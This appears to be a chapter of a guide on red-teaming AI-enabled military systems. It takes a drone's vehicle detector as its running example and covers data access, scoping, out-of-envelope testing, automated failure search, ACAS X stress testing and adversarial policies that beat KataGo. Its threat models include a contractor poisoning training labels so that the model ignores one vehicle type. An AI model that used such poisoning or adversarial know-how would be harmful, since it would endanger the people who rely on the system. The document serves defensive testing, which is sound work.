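| Supporting infrastructure | Deployed learned component; other system components; operational environment | System inputs; data processing; data storage | Documentation; model's developer; data source code; machine-learning source code; trained model | Training data; evaluation data; end users |
| Performance | Training data; evaluation data; machine-learning source code | Trained model; deployed learned component; data source code; data processing; data storage | Documentation; model's developer; system inputs; end users | Other system components; operational environment |
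| Deliberate attack | Training data; evaluation data; trained model | Machine-learning source code; deployed learned component; data source code; data storage | Documentation; model's developer; system inputs; data processing; end users | Other system components; operational environment |

Training and evaluation data are rated low for the infrastructure assessment because a tester needs the running system, not training images, to find out whether an intruder could replace the model. The performance assessment depends on the data because only they can show, for example, that the developers had no pictures of snow. For the attack assessment, the team uses the data to look for signs of tampering and to predict where the model will be weak.

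The researchers also give each resource an overall rating, which is the highest of its three ratings, so a programme should not treat the overall ratings as a list of what every team needs. A team that will check only the infrastructure, for example, can manage without the training data. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and at least one is debatable. The researchers rate the operational environment low for performance, yet their procedure compares the training data with data from the place of use. A team that is looking for failures outside the operating envelope should rate the environment higher.

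Owners typically hand over the documentation and the deployed system. The data, source code and trained model are all critical, but they are often what the vendor most wants to protect.

### Writing access into the contract

In 2020 Porter and colleagues reported that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, would not let testers attach recording instruments. A system that its developer understood well could therefore be a black box to its testers. Porter and colleagues admit that sharing goes against developers' self-interest and that the department has historically lost this argument.

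Manual 5000.101 has since required programme managers to ensure that operational and live fire testers can obtain the training data, their metadata and the model's technical specifications. The test organisations advise on contract terms, which can cover the trained parameters, the training settings and access to the developer's own computing environment. But the manual does not bind the vendor. If the signed contract omits the data, the programme manager has to buy them later from a company with no competitor. A red team from outside those test organisations should also make sure that the contract names it.

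In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense advises testers to get involved when the programme first asks industry for information, well before it invites bids. Testers can estimate how much extra testing they would need for each right the programme doesn't obtain. The programme can then ask vendors to price several levels of sharing and compare the total costs, including testing. Suppose a vendor offers a drone for $10 million with the training data and $9 million without it. If the testers expect the missing data to add $1.5 million of test flights, the bid without the data would cost $500,000 more overall.

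The contract has to cover two items that are easy to forget. One is access to computer-generated training images, which vendors may regard as valuable property even when they are willing to share real photographs. The other is the instruments that record the model's internal decisions. These add weight and need space and power, all of which are limited on a small drone. The National Academies recommend standard contract options for data rights and the protection of vendors' property, so that each programme would not have to negotiate its own terms.

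### When the vendor refuses

A team without access to the model's internals can submit its own images and study the outputs. For example, it can cover one part of a picture at a time and see when the model stops marking a lorry. Porter and colleagues warn that this kind of mapping needs many realistic inputs, preferably from the same sensor. Recorded images are adequate for testing a detector that only observes, but not a drone that flies closer when its confidence is low, because a recording cannot show the view from the new position.

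Smith and colleagues also allow the team to test a stand-in for the real system. The team might train a substitute detector on similar images, or run a copy of the system in a software container, which reproduces the original computing environment without putting the working system at risk. Findings from a substitute are provisional until the team confirms them on the real detector.

Porter and colleagues argue that testers who do not understand how a system decides must either test it exhaustively, which is impossible, or accept an unknown risk. This is about right for worst-case performance but too strong for average performance, which output-only tests can estimate if the test images are representative. Any refusal to share data belongs in the report, because the rubric of Smith and colleagues treats withheld data as a high risk.

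### A worked example for the drone's detector

Here is an invented example of a scope for the reconnaissance drone. The goal is to find out, before the fielding decision on 1 October, how the detector could mislead a company commander into thinking a road is clear. The programme manager and an infantry commander have ranked their concerns by consequence alone, because nobody yet knows how likely each one is.

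| Rank | Concern | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone alters the model so that it ignores one type of vehicle | Every company with the drone is blind to that vehicle, perhaps for months | Very severe |
| 2 | The detector misses a column | One company meets armour without warning | Very severe |
| 3 | The enemy copies the model from a crashed drone | The enemy can practise hiding from it | Severe |
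| 4 | The detector marks decoys | Analysts lose time and gunners waste ammunition | Moderate |

The commander wanted to rank the missed column first, but conceded because an altered model would affect every company at once. The team then wrote three threat models.

| Opponent | Wants | Knows | Can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column commander | To move 20 vehicles unseen for one night | That drones look for vehicles, but nothing about the model | Paint, netting, decoys, route and timing |
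| Enemy laboratory | A camouflage pattern that works against every drone | The whole model, from a crashed drone | Its own vehicles and months of computing time |
| Dishonest contractor | The detector to ignore one type of lorry | How the vendor collects and labels images | A small share of the training images and their labels |

Failures in rain, glare and snow form a separate item with no opponent.

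The team has two drones, a ground station and six weeks. It may examine the model, its source code and all the training and evaluation images at the vendor's premises, but may not take copies away. The vendor has refused to release the software that prepared the images. Smith and colleagues rate that item as high rather than critical, so the team will inspect a sample of the prepared images by hand and has allowed four extra days for this. Under the rules of engagement, the team may not fly over public roads, and the range safety officer can stop any trial.

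The scope records four exclusions, with the risk that each one leaves:

- Another team will test jamming of the radio link in November, so the fielding decision will come before the results.
- The trials take place in July. The team has 300 stored images of snow but cannot find out how the camera behaves in the cold.
- The company that labels the images has refused a visit. The team can look for altered labels but cannot judge how easily someone could alter them.
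- The findings apply only to the current version of the model. If the vendor retrains it before October, someone must decide which tests to repeat.

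## Testing in conditions outside the operating envelope

A learned component can fail outside its operating envelope even when no enemy interferes with it. Fog, dust on a lens, an unfamiliar type of lorry or a software update may be enough. A red team tests the system in such conditions to find out what it does and whether its users would notice that something was wrong.

### What military tests have found

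In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then one of the US Air Force's senior intelligence officers, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with one sensor's slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but its confidence implied an accuracy of 90 per cent.

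The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the result doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson didn't give the number of images or an accuracy figure for the original data. The 90 per cent could be the program's average confidence score, or the share of its answers that scored above some threshold. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test. The case is good evidence that a program's confidence can stay high when its accuracy drops sharply, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

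Simpson blamed the training data. Developers of driverless cars can fix such a gap by collecting more pictures, but Defense One points out that armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery of a target and very little from other angles. Pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are also much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Military developers therefore rely increasingly on artificial training images, which may have gaps of their own.

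Maven is the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The article doesn't give the analysts' score in bad weather, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from images that nobody could have read. The data are also at least two years old, and Maven may perform differently now.

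A red team can avoid these gaps by changing one condition at a time, recording accuracy and confidence separately for each condition, and giving human analysts the same images.

### From the edge of the envelope to beyond it

The team begins by listing the dimensions of the envelope, and can draw many of them from the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook. Weather includes temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind, sun angle and visibility. Terrain includes vegetation, buildings, obstacles, snow, and the colour and hardness of the ground. Pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic add clutter. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of these conditions.

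Some operating conditions change slowly, or without anyone on the battlefield noticing. The National Academies mention dirt building up on a sensor, gradual changes in the landscape and updates to a sensor's software, any of which can make new data differ from the training data. Developers may also compress a model to run on a smaller processor. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider the effects, because the compressed model may not behave like the one that passed its tests.

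The conditions to test should also include the task the system is used for. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend asking whether people intend to use a system's output as its designer meant them to. Infantry who like the drone's detector may start using it to count lorries at a river crossing. Marking the same lorry twice does little harm when an analyst is viewing the detections on a screen, but it makes the count too high.

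For the drone, part of the list might look like this (the values are invented):

| Dimension | Well inside | At the edge | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 250 m | 100 m and 400 m | 60 m and 500 m |
| Light | Noon | Just after sunrise | Dusk and moonlight |
| Rain | None | Moderate | Heavy |
| Lens | Clean | Light dust | Mud or a deep scratch |
| Vehicles | Types in the training images | The same types with unusual loads | Types absent from the training images |
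| Camera software | The tested version | The tested version with new settings | A new version |
| Task | Marking vehicles for an analyst | Marking vehicles for a gunner | Counting vehicles |

The team tests each edge while keeping all other conditions favourable, then steps beyond it until the detector fails. The shape of the decline matters as much as the point of failure. If recall falls from 87 per cent at 400 metres to 80 per cent at 450, a pilot who drifts slightly too high loses little. If it falls to 20 per cent, the pilot needs an alarm. Testers have to measure the decline. According to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the Department of Defense's test office, it is hard to extrapolate outside the tested region because there is no underlying theory.

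Most of these steps can start with stored or altered images because they are cheap. The Department of Defense advises testers to run many cheap tests and then choose a few realistic ones, leaving out conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily. If a realistic test contradicts the earlier results, the usual cause is a faulty assumption in the cheap method. For example, darkening a noon photograph doesn't lengthen the shadows or add the graininess of a camera at dusk, so a detector that does well on darkened photographs could still do badly on a real evening flight.

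### Choosing which stresses to combine

Stresses that are harmless alone can cause a failure when combined. Ten factors with three levels each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which is far too many to fly. Testers can instead use pairwise testing, in which every pair of levels from different factors occurs in at least one test.

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of levels, so testers have 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so the minimum is nine tests. In practice some combinations come up more than once, so testers need more than nine tests, but fewer than 20 are enough. The saving grows with the size of the problem. In an example from Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 20 factors at five levels have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover every pairwise combination.

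An example with four factors is small enough to check by eye. There are 81 combinations, and these nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Height | Ground | Light | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 m | Green fields | Noon | Clean |
| 2 | 250 m | Patchy snow | Low sun | Dusty |
| 3 | 250 m | Full snow | Dusk | Scratched |
| 4 | 400 m | Green fields | Low sun | Scratched |
| 5 | 400 m | Patchy snow | Dusk | Clean |
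| 6 | 400 m | Full snow | Noon | Dusty |
| 7 | 500 m | Green fields | Dusk | Dusty |
| 8 | 500 m | Patchy snow | Noon | Scratched |
| 9 | 500 m | Full snow | Low sun | Clean |

Suppose the detector misses vehicles only when full snow, low sun and a dusty lens coincide. Test 9 has full snow and low sun but a clean lens. Test 6 has full snow and a dusty lens but takes place at noon, and test 2 has low sun and a dusty lens but only patchy snow. No test combines all three conditions, so the detector passes all nine. The nine tests cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels. With ten factors there are 3,240 such combinations, of which 19 tests could cover at most 2,280.

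Testers can cover every triple by running more tests, and with only two levels per factor, the number of extra tests is modest. Colbourn lists 13 tests that cover every triple for ten two-level factors, which have 1,024 possible combinations. For the drone, each factor could have one easy level and one hard level. If the hard levels included full snow, low sun and a dusty lens, the team would catch the failure, but it would no longer test dusk or a scratched lens.

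The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from studies of ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, progressively fewer involve three or more, and hardly any need more than six. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that pairwise tests find between 50 and 97 per cent of faults, and mentions a fault in a medical device that needed a combination of four parameters.

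These results may not carry over to learned components. A typical fault in ordinary software comes from a written rule, such as one that fails when an altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. A learned detector has no such rules, and its errors may depend on thousands of pixel values that no list of factors describes. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that covering arrays (these sets of tests) may not be enough to capture the range of a learned system's behaviour.

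They are still worth using, because without them testers tend to combine the stresses they already have in mind. But one flight in snow and low sun cannot give a failure rate, so testers should repeat any combination that gives a poor or surprising result. They should use automated search to look for failures between the listed levels.

### Withdrawing and corrupting inputs

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends failure path testing, in which testers cause faults such as a lost or slow network, a shortage of memory or a crash. They check whether the system gives a clear error message, logs the fault, recovers, and loses functions in a controlled way rather than failing completely. The British discussion card *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, prepared with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, also includes lost connectivity among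 its worst-case scenarios.

The team might cut the drone's satellite navigation signal, restart the ground station in flight, or freeze the video while the drone flies on. Frozen video is the worst of these because the detector would go on marking the same lorries with high confidence, and an analyst might take several minutes to realise that nothing on the screen was moving.

Testers choose these faults by hand, so they also need a way to produce faults that nobody thought of. One method named in Manual 5000.101 is fuzz testing, in which a program generates random and unexpected inputs. The program usually starts with a valid input, alters it, runs the system on it, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. The testers save the random settings so they can reproduce any failure.

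Fuzzing finds different faults depending on what it alters. Half a video frame, a height of minus 40 metres or a clock that runs backwards tests the ordinary software around the model. A complete picture with odd colours or a smear across it tests the model itself. A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer is not, because nobody has marked the vehicles in a million altered pictures. The usual solution is to make changes that should not affect the answer and check that it stays the same. If a slight smear in an empty corner of the picture makes the detector lose a lorry in the opposite corner, testers know something is wrong without having to mark the vehicles themselves.

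Differential testing, which the manual also names, does not require known correct answers either, because it looks for disagreements between versions of a model. For the drone, it is especially useful outside the envelope to compare the full detector with the compressed copy on the aircraft, and to compare the detector's results before and after a camera software update. A disagreement does not show which version is wrong, so someone still has to check the image.

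Under the manual, operational testers should base their work on up-to-date methods, such as combinatorial, fuzz and differential testing. The manual does not require any one of them, so a programme that omits fuzzing may still comply, but it should be able to say what it did instead.

### Building the independent test data

The independent test data that Manual 5000.101 requires are the main formal provision for unfamiliar conditions. Testers keep these data from the developers, add out-of-distribution examples, draw on existing scenarios such as those that defence planners use, and allow for false or faulty inputs. The data may be real, artificial or a mixture, but the test plan must identify which are which. The set should grow over time, and the planning documents should describe how. The programme manager, together with the test organisations, appoints a trusted agent to help build and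 maintain it.

The manual suggests two ways to judge whether the data are adequate. One is to measure how much they differ from the training data. The other is to check whether features occur together in the data as they do in the field. For example, a set that looks varied could have plenty of snow and plenty of lorries but no lorries in snow.

The manual also bans test items that appear in the developers' own data, but a test set can follow this rule and still contain near-copies of that data. For example, two neighbouring frames of a video are different items but almost the same picture. If the developers train on one and the testers use the other, the test mostly measures what the model has memorised. It is safer to separate the data by flight, place and date.

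Testers should also report results for familiar and unfamiliar examples separately. Suppose a test set contains 1,950 vehicles in ordinary conditions, of which the detector finds 92 per cent, and 50 in snow, of which it finds 30 per cent. Its combined score is 1,809 of 2,000, or just over 90 per cent, which meets the contract even though the detector misses most of the vehicles in snow.

Test data become less useful as they are reused. If the testers give the developers the images of the 35 missed vehicles for retraining, the testers need new pictures of snow to test the model again. Even if the testers report only a score after each retraining, the developers can gradually fit the model to test images they have never seen.

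### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that could recognise unfamiliar inputs could warn its users before they relied on it. Engineers have several ways to attempt this:

- **Confidence:** flag an input if the model's highest score is low. This costs almost nothing, but it fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the Air Force program was.
- **Distance:** compare the numbers that an input produces inside the network with those that the training images produced, and flag it if they are far apart. An unfamiliar object that happens to produce familiar numbers gets through.
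- **Disagreement:** run several models and flag an input on which they differ. Models that share a gap in their training data may all give the same wrong answer.
- **Envelope limits:** ignore the picture and compare readings such as height and temperature with fixed limits. This is dependable for anything the drone can measure, but no instrument on board measures whether a lorry is of a new type.

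In 2023 the National Academies concluded that AI models cannot robustly detect whether data are out of distribution. Two years later Larwood and colleagues suggested notifying operators when a system reaches the edge of its design domain, but warned that the edge could be difficult to detect. They also described checking the definition of the domain as an open research question. The National Academies' conclusion and Larwood's warning are expert judgements about the technology in general, so a programme that relies on a detector has to measure how well it works on the programme's own imagery.

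Testers need to measure both the share of unfamiliar inputs that the method flags and the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose a method flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If the drone records 10,000 frames in a day and 100 of them are unfamiliar, the method correctly flags 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary frames, so about five warnings in six are false. Analysts will probably stop looking at them, just as soldiers would ignore the chemical-agent detector if it gave too many false alarms.

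The choice of unfamiliar inputs can also make the method look better than it is. Telling photographs of cats from aerial views of lorries is much easier than telling snowy fields from pale sand. The red team should use conditions that the drone could plausibly meet and that the developers did not use to tune the method.

A change may be easier to detect across a week of data than in a single frame. If dust is slowly dimming the camera, no single picture looks strange, but the average brightness falls. Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to enable timely detection of such drift. But the National Academies also call detecting gradual shifts a major challenge, and a warning after a week comes too late for a company of soldiers that relied on the drone earlier that week.

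### What counts as a pass

The contract sets no recall requirement over snow, so the team cannot fail the detector for missing vehicles there. But it can judge how the system responds to its own poor performance. *Measuring Robustness*, another card prepared with Dstl, suggests responding to unexpected inputs by switching to a predefined safe mode or referring the matter to a human operator. It adds that these responses must themselves stay predictable.

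The drone's team could accept any of four responses:

| Response | It passes if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The analyst sees and understands the warning before using the marks | The warning goes into a log that nobody reads during the flight |
| Decline | The screen plainly shows that the detector has stopped | The screen shows no marks and looks like an empty road |
| Hand over | Someone is free to take over and has time to do so | The only analyst is busy with two other screens |
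| Degrade safely | Marks become less reliable gradually and the video keeps working | The detector crashes and takes the video with it |

An empty screen deserves particular attention because it is a detector's default output. If the model recognises nothing in the snow, it marks nothing on the screen, and the company commander concludes that the road is clear.

Testing against these criteria requires real users. Manual 5000.101 calls for testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including outside its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Larwood and colleagues describe two mistakes people can make with a system that performs badly near the edge of its envelope. In their hypothetical example, an AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller, who cannot understand some of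 them in the time available. The controller may start to ignore all the recommendations, including the good ones, or may follow them without understanding them. A test that records only whether a message appeared would not detect either mistake.

The team should set thresholds before the trials. For instance, it could require a warning within ten seconds of reaching full snow, and no more than one false warning per hour over green fields. Without the second condition, a system could pass by warning constantly. A pass is stronger evidence when there are more trials. Even if the drone warns correctly on 20 out of 20 independent flights, its true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

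A safe response also depends on the mission. It is usually acceptable for a detector to stop marking vehicles, but a driverless lorry that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar could block a road under fire. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense asks testers to assess the ways to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. Testers should also assess these outside the envelope, where operators are most likely to need them.

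### Is a failure outside the envelope a defect?

A vendor may object that these tests are unfair because the contract covered only temperate country without heavy rain, the vendor priced the work on that basis, and any machine fails if used far enough outside its intended conditions. The vendor is usually right about the contract. A red team that reports poor recall in snow as a breach will lose the argument, and programme staff may then disregard its other findings.

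Operators have good reasons to use equipment in ways its contract didn't specify. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for using the bomb that way. They could adapt because they were in control throughout. An autonomous system has no operator continuously making up for its weaknesses, so the department expects that proving such new uses will largely be the testers' job.

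Users cannot always tell when a system has left its envelope. A pilot can read the drone's height from a display but cannot see that the lorries below are of a type missing from the training images. The objection is therefore strongest where users can easily see the limit and stay within it. Larwood and colleagues suggest that developers add a safety margin by designing for a wider range than users expect to need. The drone's buyer could require full performance up to 450 metres and tell pilots to stay below 400. That works for height, but there is no obvious margin to add for unfamiliar lorries.

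The conditions outside an envelope are unlimited, and each flight spent testing them leaves one fewer for testing inside it. The team should start with conditions that operators are likely to meet and in which a silent failure would do serious harm. For the drone, early snow is a much higher priority than sandstorms. The team should report a limit on the detector's use if it misses vehicles in snow, and a defect if the programme required a warning in snow and none appeared.

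## Searching for failures automatically in simulation

Testers who use a covering array or simple fuzzing choose each trial without using the results of the others. In sequential testing, they use each result to help choose the next trial. If the drone's detector finds a convoy easily from 250 metres but only just finds it from 170, the next trial should be near 170. The search can take hundreds or thousands of trials, so testers usually let a program choose them and run them in simulation.

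### How a search runs

The team first describes a scenario as a list of parameters. For the drone these might be height, sun angle, cloud, type of ground, and the spacing and speed of the vehicles, each with a permitted range. The program varies only these parameters, so if smoke isn't on the list, the search will never find a failure in smoke.

The team then defines a score for how close each run came to failure. A pass-or-fail result can't guide the search program, because every run before the first failure scores the same. Suppose the detector marks a vehicle when its confidence is above 0.5, and the team is looking for convoys that it misses entirely. The score could be the detector's highest confidence for any vehicle in the convoy. A score of 0.95 is far from failure, 0.55 is close to it, and 0.5 or less is a failure.

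Scoring a detector is easy in simulation because the simulator records where it put the vehicles. With altered photographs, the team may not know the right answer, but it can still score how badly the detector breaks a rule, such as that it should find the same lorries in a slightly darkened copy of a picture. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite researchers who combined it with fuzzing and found critical errors in obstacle-detection software for driverless vehicles.

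In this invented example, the program starts with 200 runs spread across all the ranges. None fails, and most score above 0.9, but three runs with a low sun over ploughed earth score about 0.7. The program fits a search model to these results, a quick statistical approximation that predicts the scores of untried scenarios and estimates how wrong each prediction could be. It then picks 25 new scenarios, some where the predicted score is low and some where it has little data. Without the second kind, it would keep testing the first low-scoring region and miss any others. After each batch, the program updates the model and picks again. In the fourth batch, the detector misses the convoy in a run at 148 metres, which scores 0.44.

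The search took 300 runs. If failures fill 1/2,000 of the space of conditions, 300 random runs would have had only a 14 per cent chance of finding one. The search would have had no such advantage if the scores had not changed as conditions approached a failure.

Once the program has found one failure, it will soon find hundreds more, most of them slight variations on the first. The team therefore uses a clustering algorithm to group similar failures and examines one or two from each group. The team reruns these with the same random settings to confirm that they are repeatable, and with different ones to see whether they were flukes. It then tries them in a slower, more detailed simulator and, where possible, in flight.

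### Choosing a search method

Random sampling is the simplest method and a useful baseline. It chooses each trial without using earlier results, so testers can run all the trials at the same time. Variants such as Latin hypercube sampling spread the trials more evenly across the parameter ranges, but they don't use earlier results either.

The drone example uses Bayesian optimisation. Its search model is often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a margin of error for every scenario. The method suits simulators that take minutes or hours per run, because it needs relatively few runs. The standard version becomes slow as results accumulate, because fitting the model to ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times as much calculation.

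Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure, alters and combines them, runs the new ones and repeats the process. It handles awkward parameters such as type of ground well, but its scenarios tend to become alike. Quality-diversity search avoids this, and produces a map of weaknesses, by keeping the worst result in each of many categories, such as every combination of height band and ground type. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method of this kind that looks for situations that defeat programs trained to play against others. MADRID is fast because, unlike some other methods, it doesn't have to train an opponent.

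Reinforcement learning suits failures that develop over time. An adversary program acts at every step of a run, for example by turning a vehicle or changing the wind, and learns from the outcome which actions bring the system closer to failure. Setting three values at each of fifty steps gives 150 parameters, which is too many for most Bayesian optimisation. The adversary can instead choose each action based on what has already happened in the run.

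| Method | Runs needed | Number of parameters | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Very many if failures are rare | Any | Wide, but few failures found |
| Bayesian optimisation | Tens to thousands | Up to about 20 | Moderate if the program keeps exploring |
| Evolutionary search | Thousands or more | Dozens to hundreds | Narrow, unless it keeps results by category |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands to millions | Hundreds, spread over many steps | Often variations on one failure |

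These are rules of thumb, and the best choice depends on how the score behaves in the system under test. A team that is unsure should give random sampling the same amount of computing time as its preferred method. If the two find similar numbers of failures, the score is probably a poor guide.

### Stress testing an aircraft collision avoidance system

When two aircraft come too close, a collision avoidance system tells the pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed one called ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched simulations of an ACAS X prototype for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

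A sufficiently reckless pilot can defeat any such system, so a search for just any failure would produce a list of absurd manoeuvres. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. The adversary chooses what the pilots do when they have no instruction to follow, and a statistical model of real flying gives the likelihood of each choice. The adversary's reward for a whole run is

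log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ + (R if there is a near-collision, or −d if there is not)

where p₁ to pₙ are the likelihoods of its choices, R is a fixed bonus and d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so a run made up of ordinary manoeuvres earns more than one with a wild turn. If R is large enough, the adversary learns to cause a near-collision first and then to make it more likely.

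The prototype came as a compiled program whose internal state was hidden. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the solution, in which the adversary controls the aircraft indirectly by choosing the seeds, or starting numbers, of the simulator's random-number generators. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search program can replay an encounter up to any point and try a different continuation. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of the continuations tried and spends most of its time on the promising ones, with a bonus for rarely visited branches.

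The researchers drew 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a model based on US radar data and simulated 2,000 encounters from each. They found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 encounters per position, they found a near-collision from 25 of 100 positions. In a separate comparison using two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time.

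In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. The pilot was then below the other aircraft and started to climb towards it. In some three-aircraft cases, the system instructed all three pilots to keep to the same vertical rate, so the aircraft drew closer together without gaining any vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The search found this problem without any hint, but the ACAS X developers already knew of it and were working on it.

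Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for causing a near-collision under only one of them. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they reversed the roles, 39 runs ended in a near-collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X. This search would be useful whenever a vendor retrains a model. The drone's testers could look for convoys that the old detector finds and the new one misses.

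*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, driverless cars and large language models. It also cautions that such searches guarantee nothing about performance, because they may miss some scenarios.

### Mapping the limits of an underwater vehicle

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built its Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help choose live trials of autonomous vehicles. Military test ranges can run very few of these trials, so it is wasteful to run one whose result is already certain. RAPT therefore looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario changes the outcome, and recommends trials close to them.

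*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of RAPT. A simulated underwater vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a goal and get back to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The six parameters that varied between scenarios were the positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide. The two scores were whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it returned safely. RAPT fitted a Gaussian process to the results and chose new scenarios where the predicted outcome changed steeply or where it had little data.

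The researchers tested this approach on mathematical functions with known boundaries. On one with two inputs and sharp boundaries, RAPT covered almost the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs that Latin hypercube sampling needed. Adding a third input greatly increased the number of runs required. The researchers also compared two ways of identifying the runs that lay near a boundary, and neither was consistently better. With two inputs and 5,000 runs, one method identified 88 per cent of these runs and the other 33 per cent. With three inputs and 15,000 runs, the first identified 61 per cent and the second 89 per cent. These results are weak evidence of how well the approach worked on the vehicle itself, which had six parameters and deliberately simple control software.

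In the early version, the same scenario always gave the same result. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) added ocean currents and a navigation system that gradually lost track of the vehicle's position. The study generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule on the third. The vehicle's planning software did not account for errors in its estimated position.

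This randomness weakens the search because, when the same scenario can either pass or fail, the boundary between passing and failing scenarios widens into a band. In tests on artificial functions, the adaptive search's advantage shrank as the band widened, until it spread its runs no more usefully than a method that ignored the results of earlier runs.

Mullins and colleagues got round this by grouping runs according to continuous measures, such as the distance from a waypoint, as well as by pass or fail. They give two pairs of neighbouring runs with different results. In the pair found using pass or fail, the vehicle behaved the same way both times but happened to touch a forbidden area in one run. In the pair found using continuous measures, it made a different decision about when to turn back, which is far more useful to an engineer who wants to know how the software makes decisions. For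 the drone, this means running each scenario several times and recording the detector's confidence as well as whether it found the convoy.

One of RAPT's developers led its installation at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington. The Department of Defense still listed RAPT in its September 2025 autonomy guidebook, along with two similar tools, BEAST Mode and MARGInS.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

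Searches of this kind can defeat even a system that is far better than any human at its task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The adversaries learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and they won more than 97 per cent of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings.

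The adversaries are poor Go players, and human amateurs beat them easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes. They beat KataGo by leading it into positions it misjudges. In the best-known attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such positions were probably rare in those games.

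The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help. This makes the result more worrying for a military system, because an enemy who finds a weakness in a laboratory can teach soldiers to exploit it through a simple drill.

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. On that evidence, the weakness had no reliable fix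 in 2024, and anyone who now says a program is secure should be able to show that new adversaries have failed against it.

If the vendor retrains the detector on the failures that the red team found, the drone's team needs to run a new search against the retrained model, just as it would need fresh test images.

The comparison with Go is limited because the adversaries could play as many games as they needed and chose half the moves in each, while a column commander using paint and netting to hide vehicles gets one attempt and no feedback. An enemy laboratory with a captured drone is in a much better position because it can test its ideas on the drone's detector for months.

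### From failures found to a failure rate

The results of a search do not give a failure rate. Lee and colleagues made 2,000 directed attempts from each two-aircraft starting position and found at least one near-collision from 18 per cent of the positions. They also quote an FAA figure for how often an encounter would end in a near-collision, about 1.7 in 10,000, which is roughly a thousand times lower. That figure is for a later ACAS X prototype and is based on nearly six million simulated encounters from the same radar-based model.

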